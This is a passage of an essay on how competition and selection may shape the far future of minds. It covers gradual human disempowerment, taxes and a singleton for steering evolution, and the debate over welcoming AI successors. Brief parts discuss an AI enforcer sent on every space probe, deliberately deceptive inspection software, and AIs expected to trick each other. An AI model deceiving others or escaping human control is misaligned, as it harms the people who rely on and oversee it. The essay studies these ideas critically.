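Humans could also lose influence without merging with AI and without any AI becoming selfish. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so people can put pressure on them by striking, refusing to buy or withholding cooperation. If AI does the work instead, people lose this leverage, and institutions may drift away from what people want even if every AI does what its operator asks.

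If people lose influence in one area, they could find it harder to keep in another. A company that no longer needs workers could spend more on lobbying for laws that suit it, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to listen to voters. Oil states are a rough precedent. Governments funded by oil need less tax from their citizens, and many political scientists think this makes them less accountable, though they disagree about by how much.

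Some of this would be selection in the strict sense. If companies that replace their staff with AI grow faster, and other companies copy them, then the practice varies, persists and spreads because of its effects. But the central mechanism doesn't require competition or copying. A single world government could stop listening to its citizens once it no longer needed their labour, even with no population of governments for selection to act on. In the Price equation, this change would appear in the transmission term, because an existing institution would be responding to new incentives. Reducing competition, as Hendrycks recommends, would slow the selection but would not give such a government a reason to care about its citizens.

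## Could evolution be steered, and at what cost?

Hendrycks wants companies and countries to compete less over AI. Bostrom asks what it would take to restrain competition permanently, among uploads and other posthumans as well as AI systems. He argues that evolutionary theory doesn't rule out intelligent creatures redirecting their own evolution, but they would have to act together. If only some chose to live well while others maximized their fitness, those who maximized fitness would prevail.

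Bostrom considers either preventing fitness maximizers from arising or changing conditions so that eudaimonic agents are fitter. He rejects prevention as a complete solution. Even with perfect copying, minds could become maximizers as they learned, and some of the first uploads would probably be maximizers already. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove those uploads from the population. He would still use prevention as a supplement, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

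### Changing what is fit

Bostrom denies that a society which favoured eudaimonic agents would be supporting the unfit, because fitness depends partly on laws, customs and other people's attitudes. Such a society wouldn't have to favour them everywhere. Unconscious robots that produce wealth for others could be as useful and harmless as many animals are to us. The danger comes from agents that would take over the niches in which eudaimonic agents live.

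A society could ban outsourcing, but it would lose the work that outsourcing does best. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaimonic minds enough to keep them thriving.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the maximizers' wealth grows 5% a year and the eudaimonic agents' wealth grows 4%. A government taxes the maximizers' wealth at 0.2% a year and gives the money to the eudaimonic agents, who invest it. When the eudaimonic agents hold a fifth of all wealth, the tax raises their growth rate by 0.8 percentage points and lowers the maximizers' by 0.2, so both groups' wealth grows at 4.8%. If the eudaimonic agents' share falls below a fifth, the same tax raises their growth rate by more, and their share recovers. A modest tax can therefore preserve a minority indefinitely, though a lower tax would leave it with a smaller share of wealth.

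The difficulty is deciding who qualifies, because nobody has a reliable external test for consciousness. Selection would favour minds that met the official criteria using the fewest resources, whether or not they enjoyed anything. A subsidy for music, for example, might produce many musicians that were not conscious. Officials would have to keep revising the rules, as tax authorities do when people find loopholes. More's doubts about economic planners apply especially strongly to these officials, because they would also have to judge which lives were worth living.

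### Why markets might not be enough

Governments don't tax investment just to make people enjoy themselves more today. Similarly, people who value eudaimonic lives could pay for them without a subsidy, though Bostrom gives three reasons why this might fail.

One is that property may not be secure. Maximizers could rob eudaimonic agents outright, or influence governments to pass unfair laws. Each side could steal from the other, but he expects the more productive side to gain on balance. Even if property rights were perfectly enforced, the fastest competitors could still take unclaimed resources in space, although Shulman's argument casts doubt on how much faster they would be.

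Preferences may also change. If eudaimonic agents or their descendants come to want only growth, they will use their wealth for growth alone, and a market has no mechanism for restoring the balance between eudaimonic agents and those that want only growth.

The last reason is free riding. Suppose a million people would each pay up to $1,000 to ensure that eudaimonic agents still exist in the distant future, and a fund could ensure it if everyone gave $100. If each contribution raises the chance of success by one in a million, it is worth only a tenth of a cent to the person who makes it, so everyone keeps their $100 and the fund fails. People would still pay for their own pleasures, but a market may fail to ensure that such pleasures exist long after its customers are gone.

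### From local rules to a singleton

A single country could adopt the tax, but it would grow more slowly than a rival that let the maximizers take over. The table continues the invented example, assuming that the two societies start with equal wealth and that the rival consists entirely of maximizers and grows 5% a year.

| Policy | Eudaimonic share of the society's wealth | The society's growth | Time until it holds 1% of the two societies' wealth |
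|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 0.2% a year | 20% | 4.8% | 2,300 years |
| Tax of 0.5% a year | 50% | 4.5% | 920 years |
| No maximizers allowed | 100% | 4% | 460 years |

Selection then acts again, but among societies. If the growth rates were daily instead of annual, as they might be for uploads, the 2,300 years would shrink to about six. Bostrom adds that a society that foresaw its decline might abandon the policy early, so the loss could come well before any rival overtook it.

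But a mild policy slows growth only slightly. A society that started a hundred times as rich as its rival could keep the lowest tax for 2,300 years before the rival caught up. If by then it had claimed all the territory it wanted and could defend it, local steering would have worked. Bostrom's argument holds only if competition outlasts any such lead.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors to lose to if it became less productive. He thinks it could be minimal and leave most people's lives alone. It could permit risky experiments, since it could step in later if they went wrong. Better lie detection might help a singleton form, as might a series of catastrophes that discredited a divided world.

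Before reaching this conclusion, Bostrom considers a world with no singleton, where agents fight over property. By analogy with ecology, the eudaimonic agents would be expected to die out because they are less efficient. But agents of both kinds could form alliances, and mind-scanning might let them commit to one for good. Rival coalitions would compete to recruit unattached agents. Eudaimonic agents who joined the winning side on good terms would be permanently safe, because their allies couldn't desert them.

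Bostrom regards this as a wasteful and dangerous way to reach a singleton, since the victorious alliance would itself be one. Yet it gives eudaimonic agents a way to survive by negotiating good terms rather than by multiplying quickly. They might not get such terms, because a coalition that promised to support less productive members would have fewer resources for fighting, so the winner might be one that had made few such promises. Commitments could also be hard to trust. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* expects AIs to prefer merging over fighting, but to prefer tricking each other over both.

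Bostrom's idea of a singleton is broad. It covers a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. If every arrangement that reliably stops unwanted competition counts as a singleton, then it is nearly true by definition that only a singleton can stop it. We can therefore learn little from the claim about whether the world needs a central government. The claim does imply that independent groups could not each resist competition alone, which could be false if defence is easy enough.

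A singleton would also have to stay unified as it spread through space. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including one that requires all descendants to share that desire. Checks would become stricter as technology improved, so the chance of defection would approach zero. This isn't quite enough, because the number of colonists would be growing. Suppose the first generation consists of 1,000 probes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of defecting. If every generation is ten times larger than the last and better checks halve the chance each time, the tenth generation will contain about two defectors. The chance would have to fall more than tenfold per generation to prevent this. Bostrom's other suggestion, to postpone wide settlement until the singleton can ensure its own stability, is therefore important.

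### Three ways to choose a future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Assadi asks what could prevent an evolutionary future, which he defines as one that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied and markets that people set up on purpose. An evolutionary future need not be bad, and Assadi doesn't assume that control must come from a single centre to prevent one.

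Assadi's main precedent is the rise of farming, which spread through thousands of years of territorial competition even though early farmers were less healthy than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called it the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because Stone Age people had no way to decide together and so nobody chose it. He presents this as a plausible reading of the evidence, not a settled one.

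Modern countries keep some practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, though nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi doubts that countries will remain free to keep such practices. Technology now changes too fast for selection to weed out the institutions poorly suited to any one stage of it, but that could happen if progress stopped.

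He identifies three conditions, any of which could prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban practices that help competitors win but that nobody wants. States have grown larger over history, though none has ruled the world. One might do so after a burst of growth. Britain went from about 1% of world output to 15% during the industrial revolution, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. The same growth relative to everyone else would take it only to about 75%, but that might still be enough to rule the world. The government would then have to last, because if it broke up, even after a million years, competition would shape most of what followed.

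Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same result without a world state. Assadi cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's account of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who dealt with overfishing in the 1970s. They limited licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for starting places. Each fisher then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. Countries have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

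Agreements are harder to reach when they would shift the balance of power. Even if two states agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, the weaker can't safely hand over 60% of the disputed resources, because the stronger could use them to demand the rest. Assadi discusses possible remedies, such as large deposits that a state forfeits if it cheats, or robots that rivals build together to enforce a treaty. But the rivals would have to trust the robots' software. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear warhead inspection software that appeared to work properly but could give false results. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

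A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because groups could ignore their competitors without losing control of their own future. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands were in this position while farmers took over the continents, because nobody could yet reach them by ship. It is uncertain whether defenders will have such an advantage in space.

Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. The figures here are invented. Let the chance that there is no world government be 0.6. If there is none, let the chance that strong coordination is also missing be 0.7. If both are missing, let the chance that there is no strong defensive advantage be 0.5. The bound is then

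0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21.

The true probability could be higher, because even a world government might fail to control competition. The bound assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI for long enough. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the figure falls to about 0.17.

The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are missing. Millidge's argument gives a reason to doubt this. If competition favours friendship and curiosity, it might produce a future that many people would have chosen. A one-in-four chance of that would lower the result from 0.21 to about 0.16.

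Assadi thinks people need very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future. The arithmetic alone requires less confidence. Someone who thought each condition 78% likely, given that the earlier ones were missing, would get a bound of only 1%. But to dismiss the possibility, they would also have to believe that a world government or an alliance, once it existed, would use its power the right way and keep it.

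### What control could cost

A power strong enough to steer evolution could also oppress everyone permanently. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state would have no freer country beside it to show that life could be better. Such a state could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might help it survive, because officials can reject all change more easily than they can work out which changes threaten them. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and separates the question of what to promote now from his argument about the long run.

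Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* (2021) argues that even a well-meaning world government might decay. Large software systems become so tangled that programmers eventually replace them, and legal codes grow more complex and harder to change. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. But whole biospheres, and industries with many competing firms, keep innovating. Hanson asks which group global governance resembles, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to protect it.

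The comparison is suggestive, but it supports two different fears. If a world government decays until it collapses, tyranny ends, but the uncontrolled competition that Bostrom wanted it to prevent returns. If it decays but survives, the result is closer to the lasting tyranny Caplan describes.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers the opposite danger, a government that works too well. He has long promoted futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He now worries that futarchy could make a world government competent enough to last. If its goal were to preserve itself and keep its residents happy, it might suppress every rival while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction, without failing by its own measures. The same objection applies to Bostrom's subsidies, since an efficient system for promoting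 the wrong idea of a good life could be harder to correct than a clumsy one.

Hanson also expects a world government to restrict settlement of other stars. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he reasons that a government that had limited population growth, economic competition and value drift would see independent colonies as a threat to those limits. Distance would make the colonies hard to supervise, and a single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo all of the limits. The government might therefore ban settlement beyond a manageable range. The ban would put its people at a disadvantage if they ever met aliens who had expanded freely, though Hanson thinks an encounter perhaps a billion years away would hardly influence the decision.

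The Extropians also preferred decentralized order. A singleton could still allow the social experiments they wanted, but no one could compare it with a world that had no singleton, so a mistake in its basic rules might go unnoticed.

Carlsmith is most troubled by what control would mean for successors. He recalls the myth of Cronus, who heard a prophecy that his children would overthrow him and ate them. A society that wanted to remain in charge might similarly destroy new kinds of mind before they had done anything wrong, because they might one day outcompete it. He also doubts that anyone could tell which competition to stop. Selection acts on ideas, habits, firms and states as well as minds, and a society that stopped all selection would stop learning.

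Assadi also questions whether the effort would make much difference. If competition has determined most of history and deliberate choice very little, a deliberate attempt to stop competition will probably fail too. He suggests that it may be wiser to promote multilateral coordination than a world government.

### Partial limits

Recent proposals mostly target only the worst kinds of competition. In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith lists possible bans on creating agents with locust-like values, and limits on reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. A member of his audience suggested tolerating every set of values except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but he thought people would first have to examine the other ways good values could lose. A ban on creating locusts would also miss agents that gradually became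 locust-like.

Somebody has to enforce limits on settlement. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford responds to the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that expansion into space could lead to catastrophic wars and totalitarian rule. Crawford proposes a stronger role for the United Nations or a World Space Agency in the near term, and eventually a federal government spanning several planets. A federation could leave most decisions to its members, which would reduce the risk of tyranny, but it would struggle to respond to a violation many light-years away.

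Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes solving this problem by sending the enforcer along with the settlers. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a state that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI powerful enough to overrule anyone in the new colony. The AI would stop colonists from seizing others' property, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or building anything that could destroy the universe. It would also block launches that broke agreed limits on racing, and any probe that didn't carry a copy of the AI. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves.

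This plan would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though a fairly minimal one. It addresses his worry about insecure property, because a eudaimonic colony would be safe from its neighbours. It does much less to prevent preferences from changing, since it would still let selection turn the inhabitants of a star system into fitness maximizers, as long as they caused no vast suffering and stayed within their borders.

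Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. The rules might be wrong and hard to change, so it suggests delaying the first launches to allow careful reflection, and letting legitimate authorities send updates. The AI would probably have to monitor every large industrial facility in each system. A flaw in its design could also affect every colony at once. Using different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of ten independent designs has one is nearly 10%. Using several designs is therefore safer if a flaw ruins only the colonies that use the design, but much more dangerous if one rogue colony could destroy all the others.

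The AIs could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had put the galaxies out of one another's reach. Most of the people who ever live might then be free from surveillance, though nobody could prevent vast suffering in a galaxy that went wrong. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. As of 2026, no developer can guarantee this for any advanced AI system.

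## Would it be a loss if minds unlike ours took over?

Steering evolution would be costly and dangerous, so it makes sense only if people would otherwise lose something important. Some writers doubt that anything important would be lost. They expect minds very different from ours to take over and think people should accept or even welcome this.

Their case combines three claims: that such minds will prevail, that they will have lives worth living, and that it will be good if they prevail. The second does not follow from the first, because a plague can prevail without having a life worth living. Nor does the third follow from the second, because conquerors can live well in a country they had no right to take.

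To compare the arguments, suppose our successors are the Inquirers, who are conscious, cooperate and enjoy finding things out, but don't care about art, family or humans. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom lists fourteen things that people enjoy for their own sake. The Inquirers would keep scientific discovery and philosophy, and perhaps friendship and conversation, but would lose art, literature and parenting. Their world would avoid both outcomes Bostrom fears, an economy without consciousness and one without joy.

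### Generations that replaced their parents

Hanson thinks successors with strange values are nothing new. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he argued that values have always changed, and have changed faster when human abilities grew faster. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* describes a debate in which Hanson gave the example of farming, which replaced foragers' values with obedience and respect for rank. Now that people are richer, they keep farmers' values at work but have partly returned to foragers' values at home, with more travel, art and sexual freedom. Hardly anyone thinks the foragers should have prevented modern people from existing.

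In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), whose title borrows Moravec's phrase, Hanson calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean anything in people that shapes their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now training AI to express and value love, art, law and liberty, and he expects AI to pass these on. He thinks fighting our own descendants because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

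*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, disputes the use of "descendants" for AIs. An AI can inherit a culture's ideas without inheriting anyone's DNA, and people who care about their own grandchildren have no reason to accept an AI as a substitute just because it knows the same songs. Letting AIs replace us would be a mistake in evolutionary terms, but so is contraception, and an evolutionary mistake isn't necessarily a mistake by any other standard.

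Hanson's argument from consistency is better. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can tell from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that few kinds of mind would be capable of joy. They conclude that AI would probably kill everyone and leave nothing of value. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson replies that this reasoning would condemn any descendants who change through selection or training, including human ones. He also doubts that joy is rare, or that training reveals nothing about what an AI will later want.

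When the essay reappeared on a forum in January 2026, one reader, Falk Lieder, argued that even the human taste for artificial sweeteners was predictable, because evolution gave people crude detectors for useful things and close imitations trigger them. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism that way. If he is right, nobody can tell in advance whether successors will love art or resemble the Inquirers.

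Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* reconstructs Hanson's complaint that people fear AI more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to kill or rob them, and more likely to create a future worth almost nothing. Hanson rejects both beliefs. The danger of violence is a factual question, and a reader replying to the 2012 comment points out that past descendants seldom had both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Hanson partly concedes this in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, saying that obsolete humans would be less likely to keep their property rights after a takeover by a single AI than after worldwide change.

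If ordinary human change would eventually produce a future that people today would find worthless, they could also be consistent by worrying about both that change and AI, instead of accepting both. Hanson himself worries about cultural drift.

Hanson would probably accept the Inquirers. In The Trajectory's interview *Robin Hanson*, he argues that a successor must be adaptive, so the Inquirers' indifference to family would matter mainly if it stopped them from lasting. But they have no historical precedent. Foragers, farmers and factory workers had different ideas about rank and sex, yet they all raised children and made music.

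### Pride in a designed successor

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he argues that succession is inevitable, whether to AI systems or to people who have augmented themselves with AI. He gives four reasons: no government or shared view controls the whole world, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

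These reasons support only the prediction. Sutton welcomes succession because he regards designed intelligence as one of the great stages of the universe, along with the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things reproduce without understanding how they work, but designers who understand a mind can change it. He thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he urged an audience to embrace the change "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position.

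Patel accepted the four steps but wasn't reassured. Nazis were human too, he said, and people would worry about handing power to a generation of them. He compared AI to children, whose parents can avoid planning their careers but still teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton questioned whether there are universal values to teach, and thought it rather aggressive to insist that the whole future go one's own way. But he wanted any change to be voluntary.

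That condition is hard to reconcile with his first step. If succession is inevitable because nobody can decide for the whole world, it will happen even if some people object. Sutton thinks humans could choose to be proud of the Inquirers, who would continue humanity's very old effort to understand things. But calling them offspring wouldn't make them care about humans.

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suspects that such views spread because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and less so if people see humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable. On The Gray Area, a Vox podcast, the writer Sigal Samuel discussed how the movement borrows from old religious ideas about salvation. They may both be right about its appeal, but a comforting belief can still be true, and the belief that humans are irreplaceable is also comforting.

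### An argument for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that replacing humans with artificial minds would be good. He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including happiness, love and artistic insight, and that designers can leave out cruelty, ageing and other human defects.

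Shiller's main principle is that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations if they can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, even if this changes who will exist. Most people already accept the reverse, that it is wrong to do future generations great harm for a small gain now, for example by continuing to warm the climate. Shiller sees no good reason to accept one principle and reject the other. Since the planet's resources are limited, he concludes that once artificial lives are much better than human ones and use resources more efficiently, humanity should let itself die out and leave the resources to artificial beings.

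He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could simply have fewer children, and anyone who wanted natural children could still have them. He also answers three objections:

- Hardship may make lives better, but designers could include the right amount of it.
- Medicine might perfect humans instead, but that would probably be harder than starting afresh, and humans would still need food and space.
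- Humans add to the world's diversity, but artificial minds could vary more than humans do, and a few small human communities could remain.

The last reply leaves a weaker case for letting humanity end than it may seem. Suppose a human life is worth 50 points and uses 10 units of resources, while an artificial life is worth 90 points and uses 2. With a million units, humans alone would produce 5 million points and artificial minds alone 45 million. Reserving 1% of the resources for humans would still leave a total of 44.6 million. Shiller doesn't commit himself to adding up lives in this way, but on these figures the strong reason to create artificial minds is very little reason to let humanity end, and anyone who gives human survival even a little weight of its own would keep humanity going.

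In the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment and Succession*, one contributor defends a similarly limited succession by comparing it to improving a forest. They would be delighted if a much better forest existed somewhere, and would let it replace many poorer ones, but not every forest on Earth, because variety has value. By that reasoning, Inquirers should exist somewhere, but not everywhere.

By Shiller's argument, the Inquirers would be preferable to humans if their lives were much better for them. Successors who also loved music and one another would be better still, if those things improved their lives. Shiller imagines designers who are free to choose such successors, but selection wouldn't favour minds because their lives were good for them. If the Inquirers prevailed because indifference to art saved computing power, their success would be no evidence that they had the best lives available.

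Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* gives a different reason to create successors: our own lives may have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die. The Inquirers would give a physicist some of that meaning, since they would carry on her work, but they would give a composer very little.

### Intelligence without a fixed goal

Goertzel, who accused the Extropians of social Darwinism in 2000, later defended an open future on different grounds. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) adopts David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of open-ended intelligence, a process in which many different agents reach ever higher levels of coordination without a goal set in advance. Such minds revise what they want as they learn, much as a growing child develops new interests as well as getting better at pursuing old ones. Goertzel thinks a mind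 that kept its first goals forever could not develop like this.

Goertzel considers natural selection extremely cruel and wasteful, and wants to keep only its openness. He also describes "Cosmist" goals, which put life, joy, growth and discovery above the particular traits of present-day humans. The Inquirers would meet these goals well. But Goertzel would also like humans to merge with machines and feel part of whatever follows, which would be difficult if the machines had no interest in them.

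Goertzel's goals can also conflict. A process free to revise every goal may eventually abandon joy, and he would then have to accept the result or limit openness.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, writing as a guest for Forethought, proposes that people hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The Inquirers might qualify if they were as curious about ethics as about physics. But they could understand an argument for protecting humans and still not care.

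### The claims of people now alive

Bostrom uses the example of a plague that kills every mammal to answer anyone who thinks fitter agents are more deserving of the world's resources. Few people say this openly, but he suspects that the view persists as deference to the natural order or as a belief that might makes right. Hanson comes close to it when he appeals to what natural selection favours. A world won by the Inquirers would be far better than one won by a plague, but only because the Inquirers think and feel.

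Bostrom would call a society of unconscious successors uninhabited. The Inquirers are conscious by assumption, but real people would have to decide without a reliable test for consciousness. On the figures above, replacing all humans would raise the expected total if the chance that the successors were conscious and had good lives were more than one in nine. That is a poor reason to take an irreversible gamble, because people could wait for better evidence. Waiting a few centuries would use up very little of a future that might last billions of years.

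The interests of people already alive also matter. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) imagines painlessly killing everyone on Earth and replacing them with six billion very similar people. Lives would be about as good as before, but he thinks this would be clearly wrong because it would kill six billion people against their will. For similar reasons, he wants as many existing people as possible to have the chance to become posthuman, rather than be replaced by posthumans.

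Under this objection, it would be wrong for the Inquirers to take the land and energy that people needed to live, however good the Inquirers' own lives were. The objection would not apply if they inherited the Earth after humanity had dwindled by choice. Shiller and Sutton also reject imposing the change on people, so they disagree with Bostrom more about what should come after living people than about how to treat them.

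### What people might lose or discover

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes the radical kind, which would take people far beyond present human abilities. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences can be valuable for members of one species but not another. Even if a posthuman life were splendid by posthuman standards, a person could reasonably refuse it because it would cut them off from much of what gives their own life meaning. A father who became an Inquirer would stop caring about his daughter, and the fact that he wouldn't miss caring about her is hardly a reason to become one.

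Agar's argument is most convincing for people deciding whether to change. It is weaker against creating new beings, because an Inquirer who never loved art has lost nothing. An ape could also have used it as a reason not to become human.

Bostrom thinks humans may be no better placed to appreciate a posthuman life than chimpanzees are to understand human ambitions or philosophy. The ways of living open to humans are a tiny part of what is physically possible, so some of the others may be extremely valuable. He illustrates this with the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Some posthuman values may therefore already be ours, although we can't yet appreciate them.

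Bostrom wants people to explore new ways of living gradually, by choice, and without risking everyone's future. This is very different from approving of whatever selection produces. Some untried ways of living are presumably dreadful, and selection favours those that spread, whether or not anyone would want them on reflection. Bostrom also points out that people can add a great deal to their abilities and remain the same person, while losing abilities threatens their identity sooner.

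By Lewis's standard, an Inquirer's delight in mathematics that no human can follow might well be a value for us. It is much harder to believe that fully informed people would want to stop loving their children. But nobody can be sure without becoming an Inquirer, and anyone who did would then judge the matter as an Inquirer. They would need to be able to change back, and they might see no reason to.
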